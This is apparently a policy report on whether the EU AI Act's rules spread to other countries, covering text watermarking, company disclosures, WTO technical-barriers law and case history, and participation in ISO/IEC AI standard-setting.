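The EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up their work and aimed to publish by late 2026. In September 2026 Slaughter and May wrote that the standards were "still nowhere to be seen". The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only when standards and guidance were available, but the final amendment set fixed dates. Companies may therefore have to comply in December 2027 even if no standard is available.

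Outside Europe, the missing documents matter more than the delay itself. A company in Kenya that wanted to build its hiring software to the EU's requirements today could read the law, but not the documents meant to explain how to comply with it. Other governments cannot copy those documents either, and may turn to the ISO and IEC standards on AI that they can already buy.

### Does complying with the AI Act change the product?

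The AI Act may not spread to other countries as the GDPR did, though many people expected it to. Schwab and colleagues set out an argument for this, which they credit to Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School. A developer trains one model at great expense and sells it everywhere, but the paperwork around it, such as risk assessments and disclosures, differs between markets. The developer can give its European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, as the hiring company does in the example above. On this view AI compliance is divisible, so the condition for the Brussels effect that matters most to smaller states is not met.

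In an article for Tech Policy Press, Christoph proposes a way to avoid the same costs. If regulators in Canada, Japan and Australia agreed on what a safety evaluation must report, a developer could prepare one package for all of them instead of a separate one for each. The report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities and which hazards they covered. Each country could then apply its own threshold. Christoph admits that this suits countries that import AI better than countries that want their own evaluation industry, which may accept higher costs to build one.

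The opposing argument, which Schwab and colleagues credit to Iradukunda (2025), is that the safety measures in the Code of Practice act on the model itself. Customising a model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

Each argument is right about a different part of the Act. Companies can limit documentation for high-risk systems to the EU market. They can't limit testing for dangerous abilities in the same way, because the test covers the same model that people use in Chile. But the test protects Chileans only if the developer acts on the results. If the developer retrains the model, users everywhere benefit. If it adds a filter, it can choose which countries get it. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable and says so in its report to the AI Office, the model stays as it was, and Chile's government may never see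 the report.

Improvements in developers' safety practices are also hard to attribute to the Code. Several leading developers tested their models for dangerous abilities before it existed, and California now imposes its own duties on developers of the largest models. When one of these companies improves a safeguard worldwide, the cause could be EU rules, California's law or the company's own judgement. The Code probably has the most effect on developers that would otherwise have tested less, provided that they sign it.

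#### The watermark test

The rule on marking AI-generated content allows a clearer comparison because two large developers faced the same new duty for text and made different choices.

A language model writes by choosing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Often several choices are about equally good, and a random number settles which one appears. A text watermark replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key and on the preceding words. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow the pattern more often than they would by chance. The method works poorly on short passages and on computer code, where the model has little choice.

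Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, marks text from its supported models everywhere it offers them. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the AI Act as the reason for the watermark and says the company applied it worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". By November the company had extended the marks to some models it released before the rule took effect, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

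OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Businesses anywhere that build on its models can turn the watermark on, according to OpenAI's help pages.

This is strong evidence that text watermarking is divisible. The watermark acts while the model is writing and requires no retraining, so in the formula it resembles the filter more than the trained safeguard. Anthropic's choice looks like a Brussels effect, but Slaughter and May suspect that the company made it more to save computing power than to adopt EU rules globally, because running a separate version for each region takes many more chips. The choice may also not last, since the company says it will continue to evaluate other approaches. Its announcement angered many users, which gives it another reason to reconsider. Some of them feared that the mark would appear on human writing that Claude had only corrected.

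The comparison does not settle Iradukunda's argument, which concerns safety measures against catastrophic risks. No developer is known to have trained one model for Europeans and a more dangerous one for everybody else. That may show such measures are hard to limit to one market, or only that they have not yet reduced any developer's sales enough to make it try.

Even a watermark that is applied worldwide may be of little use to a smaller state, because readers cannot see it and only people with access to the key can check for it. Anthropic offers its detector to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, but the only civil society groups it lists are those in the EU. OpenAI accepts applications from universities and similar institutions. It published results for the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to flag one unmarked text in a hundred by mistake.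 Before adjustments, the detector caught 69 percent of marked texts in Spanish and 42 percent in Romanian. The results leave out Swahili, Hindi and Arabic because the law that prompted the work does not require them.

OpenAI's approach has one advantage for smaller states. Once a developer has built a feature for Europe that it can switch on or off by country, turning it on elsewhere costs much less than developing it. A firm that would leave a country of five million rather than pay to develop a watermark has little reason to leave if it only has to change a setting. Divisibility weakens the de facto effect, but it can strengthen the de jure effect by making other countries' laws cheaper to comply with, as long as those countries pass such laws and can tell whether companies obey them.

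### How the 2022 forecast has fared

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung made the fullest case that the AI Act would spread beyond the EU. They expected parts of the law to have both a de facto effect, where companies follow EU rules elsewhere, and a de jure effect, where other governments adopt similar rules. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely among large American technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk.

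Four years later, nobody can test the main prediction, because the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. The general-purpose rules, which have caused most of the debate since, were added to the Act late. Engler, also writing in 2022, expected companies to vary widely in how much they would separate their European operations from the rest, and so far the watermarks fit his forecast better.

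Governments have copied the EU AI Act less than optimists hoped. South Korea's law and Brazil's bill share its risk tiers and transparency duties, but the US federal government, the United Kingdom and China have chosen lighter or different rules. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the record "mixed". It also notes that debate has moved towards the cyber risks of the most capable models and towards independent testing before release, whereas the Act mostly leaves testing to the developer.

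Crum doubts that the GDPR is a good guide to how the AI Act will spread. The GDPR built on decades of earlier privacy rules, but regulators are still working out what the main risks of AI are, so the Act is largely procedural and leaves much to decide later. Crum therefore expects what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions try their own rules, watch each other's results and copy what works. The EU would be one influential participant among several, and would borrow from the others too.

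Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* adds a political reason for doubt. Many governments now want control over their data and their own models trained on their own languages. They are less willing to adopt foreign rules wholesale than they were for e-commerce. The United States has also put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. The EU has already delayed parts of the Act, which makes it harder to persuade foreign parliaments to follow it.

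These criticisms mostly concern imitation by governments. They are less relevant to whether companies change their behaviour, and the best evidence on that covers only what companies publish.

### What 3,000 companies disclose

*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, presents the foundation's data on how businesses govern their use of AI. The dataset covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors and draws on public disclosures and survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

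Among companies that cite the AI Act, 47 percent have their headquarters outside the EU, a figure that drew attention. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the numbers behind it. Of 2,973 companies, 13 percent had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, or about 205 companies, referred to the Act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, roughly 3 percent of the whole sample.

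The locations of the non-EU companies matter for smaller states. Just under 40 percent were North American, about 28 percent were Asian, and about 24 percent were from European countries outside the EU, mainly Britain, Switzerland and Norway. That leaves around 8 percent, or about eight companies, for the rest of the world, including Africa and Latin America. The Foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to align.

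The data cannot support Hajdari's claim that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so where a firm has its headquarters does not determine whether the law binds it. Many of the American companies on the list are large technology firms with European customers. If such a firm cites the Act because it must obey it in Germany, that is ordinary compliance, and it becomes a Brussels effect only if the firm also applies the rules where it does not have to.

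A citation shows that somebody in the company knows about the EU AI Act and thinks it worth mentioning to investors or customers, and awareness usually comes before compliance. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight of AI. But the non-EU companies may have been better organised to begin with, and companies with large legal departments tend to publish more and have more governance in place.

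Practice lags well behind. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would operate. Thomson Reuters reports that 72 percent of companies in the dataset did not assess AI's impact. A bank in Ghana that buys software from one of the 96 firms learns almost nothing about the product from the supplier's reference to the AI Act.

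A better test would compare what customers in different countries receive. Once the high-risk rules apply, a researcher could buy the same hiring software in Germany and Ghana and check whether the Ghanaian version came with the same logs, documentation and controls for human oversight.

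## What world trade law says about foreign and international standards

A smaller state that copies an EU rule or an American test into its own law also has to think about the exporters who must comply. In the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which took effect in 1995, all 166 members of the WTO have promised not to use product rules as needless barriers to trade.

The agreement makes a regulation harder to challenge successfully if it follows an international standard, but gives no such protection to one based on another country's national standard. A large power therefore gains a lot by turning its own standard into an international one, because other governments then have a legal reason to use it.

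### The articles that matter most

Each government decides how much risk to accept, but the agreement limits the measures governments can use to control that risk. Under Article 2.1, a government must treat an imported product no less favourably than a similar product made at home or in any other country.

Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". The article lists national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety and the environment, but other objectives can also be legitimate. The complaining country usually proposes an alternative, such as a warning label instead of a ban, and has to show that it would restrict trade less, serve the objective at least as well, and be within the regulating government's means.

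Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement requires governments to use relevant international standards, where they exist, as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' purpose, for example because of the climate or a basic technological problem. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise. The presumption is no defence against a charge of discrimination. It may also be unavailable for some AI rules. For example, protecting equal treatment is a legitimate reason to regulate biased software, but Article 2.2 does not name it as an objective.

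Article 2.7 asks governments to consider accepting other countries' regulations as equivalent to their own, even when the details differ. Article 6 does much the same for foreign test results. These provisions help a country with few testers, which could accept approvals from the EU, Japan and the United States instead of choosing one of them. They help it less as an exporter, because the governments of large markets only have to consider accepting its regulations and test results.

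Developing countries get some help and some leeway. Under Article 11, members must, on request, advise other members on technical regulations and help them set up standards bodies and testing systems, with priority for the poorest countries. This help is given on "mutually agreed terms", so the donor has a say in the content and will naturally teach the standards it knows. Article 12.4 recognises that developing countries should not have to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. A country that relies on Article 12.4 must still avoid discrimination and unnecessary restrictions, and has to find something to use instead.

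Under Article 2.9, a government must notify the WTO of a draft regulation that may significantly affect trade if the draft departs from international standards or no relevant international standard exists. Other members can then comment while the text can still change.

### How Peru used a standard against the EU

Peru won the leading case on Article 2.4 in 2002. European law reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European waters, so Peruvian exporters could not use the name in Europe for a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. An international standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, let sellers call such fish sardines if they added a country, a region or the species, as in "Pacific sardines".

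The question was whether the EU had used this standard as a basis for its rule. The EU argued that European consumers expected the word "sardines" alone to mean the European fish. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, held that a rule contradicting a standard cannot be based on it. It also held that the complainant must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate. Peru had done so, since a label reading "Pacific sardines" would not mislead consumers. The EU changed its law the following year.

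Peru could not have persuaded the EU by threatening to close its market. The standard gave it an argument that did not depend on its size. But the ruling also makes it harder for countries to ignore standards they had little part in writing. The EU had argued that a standard should count only if it was adopted by consensus, and the Appellate Body disagreed.

### Which bodies count as international

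The TBT Agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count as international. The WTO's separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names Codex, among others. In November 2000 the TBT Committee, which includes all WTO members, tried to fill this gap with six principles for developing international standards.

| Principle | What a standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish its plans and drafts, and leave time for comments |
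| Openness | Let relevant bodies from all WTO members take part at every stage, without discrimination |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile opposing views |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to real regulatory and market needs, and prefer performance requirements to fixed designs |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating other international bodies' work |
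| Development dimension | Make it practically possible for developing countries to take part |

In 2012 the Appellate Body decided part of a tuna dispute between Mexico and the United States on the question of openness. American law set conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", and Mexico's fishing methods did not meet them. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition in a dolphin conservation treaty that both countries had joined. The Appellate Body ruled that the treaty's members were not an international standardising body, because a new country could join only if the existing members agreed to invite it. Requiring an invitation would have been acceptable only if the invitation followed automatically once a country expressed interest. By relying on the committee's 2000 decision to interpret the agreement, the judges gave the six principles more legal weight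 than committee guidance normally has.

Mexico won on the separate ground that the American rules discriminated, because they were stricter for the waters where Mexico's fleet fished than for other oceans with similar risks to dolphins. WTO arbitrators later allowed Mexico to retaliate against $163 million of American trade a year, but by the end of 2018 the Appellate Body had found that a revised American rule complied with WTO rules.

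By the same test, European harmonised standards are not international, since CEN and CENELEC do not admit standards bodies from all over the world as members. NIST's tests are not international either, although developers anywhere can submit software to them. Bodies like the IEEE, which take companies and individuals from any country, are harder to classify. The United States argues that they qualify if they follow the six principles, while the EU prefers ISO, the IEC and the ITU, where countries are represented. The dispute over WAPI, China's alternative to Wi-Fi's security standard, showed why engineers care about which bodies qualify. If WAICO began to write standards, it would face the same question of whether any WTO member can join on equal terms.

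Opening a standards body to all countries is easier than getting them to take part. When the TBT Committee discussed standard-setting in November 2026, its members acknowledged that developing countries often lack the money and technical experts to participate, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Even with no African delegates present, a formally open body can produce a standard that African governments must use as a basis for their rules.

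### When a strict health rule survives

Two tobacco cases show how far a government can go in protecting health, and where it is likely to lose.

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to young people, including clove, but left menthol on the market. Indonesia made nearly all the clove cigarettes sold there, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. Indonesia challenged the ban as unnecessary and discriminatory. The first panel accepted that banning clove cigarettes could reduce youth smoking, and found that Indonesia had not proved the ban was more restrictive than necessary. But in 2012 the Appellate Body upheld the finding of discrimination, because menthol also makes it easier for young people to start smoking. The United States argued that banning menthol would leave millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate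 Body answered that smokers are addicted to nicotine, which other cigarettes would still supply.

A country that required safety tests for imported toys with AI but exempted similar toys from its own factories would have the same problem. It could lose a trade dispute even if its rule were entirely justified.

Indonesia's victory did not change which cigarettes Americans could buy. The United States kept menthol on sale, and in 2014 Indonesia accepted other trade benefits in return for dropping its request to retaliate.

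Australia successfully defended a stricter law. From December 2012 it required drab brown cigarette packets with brand names in a standard typeface, the first such law in the world. Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained, though Ukraine later suspended its case. The complainants proposed alternatives such as higher taxes and a minimum purchase age of 21. In 2018 the WTO panel found that these were not substitutes for plain packaging, since a government can use several measures together and each adds to the effect. The Appellate Body agreed in 2020.

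Australia also claimed the presumption under Article 2.5, because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty recommend plain packaging. The panel was not persuaded that the guidelines amounted to an international standard for such packaging. Australia still won because it showed, with studies and sales data, that the law contributed to its aim. This is fairly encouraging for AI, since a government that wants to require a test can still defend it with evidence when no international standard exists.

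However, the case took eight years from the first complaint to the final ruling, and few small countries could afford to defend a law for that long. Even the threat of a challenge can delay a law. In 2013, New Zealand's government announced that it would wait for the outcome of the challenges to Australia's plain packaging law before passing its own, which did not pass until 2016.

### A test for medical devices

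Suppose a country of five million wants to regulate X-ray machines whose software flags signs of tuberculosis. It copies an American national standard that requires the software to find 95 percent of cases in a trial on 2,000 local scans before the machine goes on sale. The trial costs $200,000, which is more than the $150,000 profit a Japanese manufacturer makes from the ten machines it sells there each year.

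The company cannot bring a WTO case itself, so it has to persuade Japan's government to do so. The United States is less likely to complain, because its manufacturers already design their products to the standard and have an advantage over their competitors.

Japan could raise several objections. The 95 percent threshold is a technical regulation, and the trial is a conformity assessment, which is subject to similar rules in Articles 5 and 6.

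| Articles | Japan's objection | The country's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 5.1 | It accepts trials run by American laboratories but not by equally good Japanese ones | Accept results from any competent laboratory |
| 2.2 and 5.1 | A cheaper test would protect patients as well | Show what the cheaper test would miss |
| 2.4 and 5.4 | It ignored ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices | Show that ISO 14971 does not measure whether the software finds the disease |
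| 2.7 and 6.1 | It refused to consider Japanese approval as equivalent | Consider it, and explain any refusal |
| 2.9 and 5.6 | It did not notify the draft | Notify early and answer comments |

The objection to accepting only American results is the most serious, but also the easiest to avoid. The country should have the stronger argument on ISO 14971, because that standard covers how manufacturers identify and control risks but does not set an accuracy level, and Japan would have to prove that it was enough for the country's purpose. If it is a developing country, it could also cite Article 12.4, although it would be awkward to defend requiring an expensive trial by pointing to limited means.

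The hardest argument would be about cost. Japan might propose that the country accept Japanese approval and add a trial on only 300 local scans, which would cost $30,000 and leave the manufacturer a first-year profit of $120,000. If a fifth of the scans in either trial show tuberculosis, the small trial would include 60 cases and the large one 400. Software that really finds only 90 percent of cases would pass the small trial by luck about one time in seven, but would pass the large one less than one time in a thousand. The country could use this difference to show that Japan's alternative protects patients less. Its case would be much weaker if a Japanese trial had already tested the software on thousands of similar patients.

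A country may therefore copy an American standard, but it has to justify the content on grounds other than that the United States requires it. If ISO later adopted the same text, the country could keep its law unchanged and gain the presumption under Article 2.5.

### When AI is a service

The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it applies when a hospital buys an X-ray machine with the software built in. If the hospital instead sends its scans over the internet to a company abroad and pays a monthly fee for the analysis, it is probably buying a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. The same model may give the same diagnosis in both cases. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* gives self-driving cars as an example of products that combine goods and services, which makes it harder to decide how to check them.

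The GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.4, so governments have no general duty to base rules for services on international standards. Its rules on opening markets to foreign suppliers bind a country only in the sectors it has listed, and many countries have listed few. In the service sectors that use AI most, 20 percent of WTO members have made full commitments and 23 percent partial ones, while almost 80 percent of low-income members have made none. A smaller state therefore often has more legal freedom to regulate a chatbot than an X-ray machine, although it cannot favour one foreign country's suppliers over another's unless it has reserved the right to do so.

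This matters most for general-purpose models, which people mainly use over the internet. Trade law would be unlikely to prevent a country from requiring developers to test such models for dangerous capabilities, but it would not give other countries a reason to adopt the same test. The law is less clear for models that people download and run on their own machines, because governments have never settled whether software delivered without a disc or device is a good or a service.

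Even for goods, some AI rules may fall outside the TBT Agreement. A technical regulation sets out product characteristics or "related processes and production methods". A rule that requires a product to have a built-in log clearly describes the product. A rule that requires the manufacturer to keep records of its risk meetings is less directly related to the product, and lawyers disagree about how close the link must be. In 2024 the panel in Malaysia's palm oil case against the EU took a broad view, treating the EU's conditions for counting a fuel as renewable as product characteristics, although they do not change the fuel itself. A government could use the same reasoning to argue that the agreement covers AI risk classes, but no panel has ruled on that.

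Governments have sometimes used these limits as a defence. South Korea once told the TBT Committee that its standard for mobile internet software was a technical interface and belonged under the GATS (Lachmann 2025, *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*). India argued that its telecommunications rules were exempt because they served national security, and the United States replied that national security is one of the objectives the agreement covers. More recently, governments answering complaints about digital rules have stopped making such arguments. The EU notified its AI Act to the committee even though much of the software it regulates is not built into a physical product.

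Other trade agreements do little to fill the gap. Only 2 percent contain explicit provisions on AI, according to the WTO, and those mostly promise cooperation. About 7 percent deal with source code. Some of these bar governments from requiring access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale, which could hinder inspectors who want to see how a product works.

### How governments handle most complaints

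A country that wins a case today may be unable to enforce the ruling. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. The losing side can still appeal, and the case then stops. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and a number of other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. Peru could therefore use arbitration in a dispute with the EU, but Indonesia could not use it in one with the United States. A smaller state can also block a ruling against itself by appealing, but it is then more exposed to direct pressure from a larger partner. The appeals system seems unlikely to be repaired soon. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members ended a recent meeting with no decision on reform.

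Even when the system worked, most complaints never became formal cases. A government that dislikes another's rule usually raises a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, which meets three times a year. Other members can support the concern, and the government responsible for the rule replies. Members had raised 886 concerns by late 2025, according to Lachmann, while only 11 disputes had led to findings under the TBT Agreement. The procedure is inexpensive and sometimes works. In November 2026 the committee discussed 79 concerns, and the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada reported progress over Indonesia's law on certifying halal products, according to the WTO.

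#### AI measures and concerns

The WTO describes the number of notified measures that mention AI directly as "still limited" and gives three examples, one each from China, the EU and Kenya. Counts are much higher when they include related subjects. Locks (2023) put the number of notified cybersecurity measures at around 80, with 65 percent of them from 2020 or later. A 2024 count that Lachmann cites found around 500 measures on digital products of all kinds.

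The WTO counted 71 trade concerns about "AI-related goods", 38 of them in the TBT Committee, but these cover items such as chips, wafers, gallium and germanium. They are mostly disputes over hardware and have little to do with whether AI is safe. In the services council, members had raised only six concerns about the digital economy. That council also receives fewer notifications of new laws. By July 2025 it had received 811 in its entire history, 90 of them about digital regulation, whereas the TBT Committee received 4,334 in 2024 alone.

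#### The complaint about the AI Act

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern about it in March 2022. Among eight points, China asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to drop inspectors' power to see source code. The EU replied that it had taken account of a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and had kept the wording broad to cover future technology. It added that inspectors would need to give reasons for requesting source code and might need the code to check high-risk systems. China raised the Act again later that year and in 2023, asking about conformity assessment and whether the fines were proportionate. The EU said that the fines followed the model of earlier laws such as the GDPR.

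China eventually stopped asking for a new definition without having persuaded the EU, and the final definition remained broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU was explaining its decisions without really inviting changes. Governments that have staked their reputation on a law will probably behave this way. Lachmann finds the same pattern in complaints about China's cybersecurity and encryption laws, which other members have raised more than 25 times each since 2017, often by referring to their previous statements. No concern about digital trade has yet become a formal dispute.

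Governments also keep raising a matter to show companies at home that they are trying and to avoid appearing to accept the rule. The exchanges are public, so officials in a smaller state considering copying the AI Act can read China's objections and the EU's answers before they draft anything. The committee is limited as a place to agree on common rules, though. When members discussed digital products there, they recognised that international standards have limits on matters such as privacy, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *WTO worried over digital tech, IDP regulatory fragmentation*.

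Smaller states have so far made little use of the procedure for AI and other digital products. Lachmann identified 47 digital concerns in the TBT Committee up to summer 2025, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States. The sample is small and he chose the cases by hand, but the imbalance is large. Smaller developing countries, which raise concerns about other products, hardly appear. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand founded their own digital trade agreement, so they clearly have officials who follow the subject, yet only New Zealand has taken part in any of these discussions.

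## Who writes the international AI standards

Trade law gives governments a reason to follow international standards, so the people who write them influence even countries that never sent anyone to the meetings. Most international AI standards are written by subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which ISO and the IEC created in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab will chair it until the end of 2027. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020. iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* now lists 45.

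### How SC 42 makes a standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, and each has one vote. Participating members promise to vote and contribute, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members. *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights* (Tripathi, 2025), a master's thesis based on published documents, describes India, Australia and South Korea as participating members.

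| Stage | What happens | What a smaller state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise experts | Propose, vote or offer an expert |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | Send an expert |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the experts answer | Send comments |
| Enquiry ballot | All national bodies may vote, including those outside SC 42 | Vote and comment |
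| Final ballot | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | Vote |
| Publication | ISO and the IEC sell the standard | Buy it |
| National adoption | Each national body decides whether to republish it | Adopt, modify or ignore it |

A draft passes the enquiry ballot if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 can stop a draft. Smaller states could block a standard together if they agreed on what was wrong with it, but to change the text they need someone in the working group. Kenya's vote for WAPI, for example, gave it no influence on the wording.

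ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, UNESCO and the OECD among the organisations that can take part in SC 42 without a vote. They can read drafts and send comments, which gives consumers and workers a voice that their national delegations may not provide.

A country can adopt a published international standard as a national standard. In Rwanda, somebody requests a standard, according to the Rwanda Standards Board's *NSD Work Programme July December 2025* (2025). A committee prepares a draft, the public comments on it, and the board approves and publishes it. If Rwanda is adopting an ISO standard without changes, the committee cannot alter the requirements, however many objections it receives. Some governments welcome this limit. About half of the national standards bodies in low- and middle-income countries see adopting an international standard as a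 way to avoid lobbying by local firms, according to the World Bank's *National Standards Bodies* (2025).

### Who pays and who turns up

ISO does not pay the experts who write its standards. Under the ISO/IEC directives, the costs of the work include travel, experts' time and the dues that national bodies pay to support the offices in Geneva. An expert's employer usually pays the salary and often the airfare, so organisations with a commercial interest in a standard find it easiest to take part. Companies supply about half of the members of national technical committees in high-income countries and about a third in low-income ones.

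A large company can also work through several countries by joining their national standards bodies, each of which has a vote. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) cites reports that some technology companies are doing this for AI, and are hiring consultancies in countries where they have no office. A smaller state's vote may therefore reflect a foreign company's views, particularly if nobody else in the country follows the subject.

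The same report is the fullest attempt to measure participation. The World Bank and ISO sent a questionnaire to ISO's 173 members, and 116 replied between March and June 2025. The table gives 2024 averages per national standards body, taken from slides by the World Bank (2025). The committee figures cover ISO and IEC technical committees of every kind, and the delegate figures count people sent to ISO committee meetings. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

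| Country group | Bodies that replied | Committees joined | Delegates sent | Delegates per committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 13 | 20 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lower-middle-income | 28 | 41 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Upper-middle-income | 34 | 125 | 65 | 0.5 |
| High-income | 41 | 228 | 525 | 2.3 |

A high-income country joins about eleven times as many committees as a low-income one but sends 58 times as many delegates to their meetings. Many low-income members probably belong to committees whose meetings they never attend.

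The World Bank also reports that low-income countries participate in 7 percent of active ISO technical committees and high-income countries in 84 percent. These shares almost certainly describe the average country in each group, since 20 committees would be 7 percent of about 271, and 228 would be 84 percent of the same total. They therefore do not mean that 93 percent of committees have no low-income member. Thirteen low-income countries with 20 memberships each could together cover most committees, although many of them probably choose the same ones. Eleven of the 24 low-income members did not answer the survey, and if the least active bodies were the least likely to reply, the true averages for the group are lower.

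ISO's *International Standards at the heart of development* (2025) says that "any country has full and equal opportunity to engage" through its national body. This is true under the rules, but national bodies have very unequal budgets. The median body had $2.09 million to spend in 2024 in low-income countries and $13.2 million in high-income countries, and those in low-income countries often have to run laboratories and certify products as well. If following one committee properly takes half the time of an engineer who earns $20,000 a year, plus two trips at $4,000 each, it costs $18,000 a year. Following 20 committees would then cost $360,000, about 17 percent of the median low-income body's budget.

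Poor countries do join standards committees when a subject matters enough to them. At least sixteen African countries participate in an ISO committee on toilets that work without sewers, according to ANSI's *Participation ISO/PC 305 Sustainable Non-sewered Sanitation Systems*, and Senegal shares the secretariat with the United States. By contrast, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), SC 42's parent committee, listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African members, and Brazil was the only Latin American member.

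### Adapt, align, author

The World Bank advises developing countries to "adapt, align, author". A country whose firms and inspectors have little capacity should adapt international standards to local conditions, for example by starting with easier requirements. As capacity grows, it should align its domestic standards with the international ones. With more wealth and expertise, it should increasingly author standards, by writing new ones or revising old ones.

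A country can be at different stages in different fields. Ethiopia writes standards for teff, a local grain, and adapts foreign ones in other fields. India leads work on low-voltage electricity but adapts standards on fuel efficiency. The World Bank also urges countries at every stage to attend international meetings, because their delegates learn there and can explain local problems.

The argument for adapting international standards is that a strict rule nobody can meet does harm. Small firms leave the formal economy, inspectors enforce the rule unevenly, and some take bribes. But local companies may persuade the government to weaken a standard and then resist attempts to tighten it. The World Bank therefore treats departing from international standards as a last resort. Exporters also cannot use an adapted version, because foreign buyers expect the full one.

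According to the Bank's own survey, when low-income countries cannot comply with an international standard, their national bodies tend not to adopt it at all, while bodies in richer countries are more likely to lower its requirements. The countries the first step is meant for are therefore the least likely to take it, perhaps because rewriting a standard also takes expertise.

The sequence suits some AI standards better than others. A government could let a small local company that sells hiring software start with a shortened list of procedures and add the rest over five years. But it would gain little from adapting a test for dangerous capabilities, because the model comes from abroad and has the same abilities in every country, so an easier test would only make it look safer.

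Timing is another problem, because a country that waits until it is rich enough to write AI standards will find that others have already written them. Participants at a January 2026 meeting said developing economies need ways to take part "before the rules are set", according to ISO and World Bank's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* (2026).

Several remedies are already in use. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026) mentions an ISO programme that pays for delegates from developing countries, fellowships and training for newcomers, and twinning between the standards bodies of richer and poorer countries. Online meetings have reduced travel costs, and ISO has a 2026–2030 action plan for developing countries. The World Bank also proposes tiered standards, with a basic level and stricter levels in the international text, and advises each country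 to pick the few committees that matter most to its economy.

Paying for travel is the easiest of these to arrange, but it solves the smaller part of the problem. The World Economic Forum (2026) attributes low participation to a shortage of people with the right skills, and a country with three AI specialists may not want to assign one of them to committee drafts. Sharing the work may be the best use of their time. If five neighbouring countries each followed a different working group and advised the others on what changes to seek in its text, they could cover five groups between them, and each could still cast its own vote.

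### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Officials in smaller states will probably encounter ISO/IEC 42001 more than any other international AI standard, because companies can obtain a certificate for it. SC 42 published the standard in December 2023, and it applies to any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, identifies the risks of its AI systems and decides how to treat them. It must also assess how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, checking the quality of data and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation may leave out controls it does not need, but it must explain why.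 Finally, it audits itself, reports the results to management and corrects any problems.

An outside firm, not ISO, issues the certificate after examining the documents, interviewing staff and checking that the organisation follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. In smaller states the auditor may well be foreign. The World Bank reports that Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for all ISO standards, compared with 12,000 in Germany.

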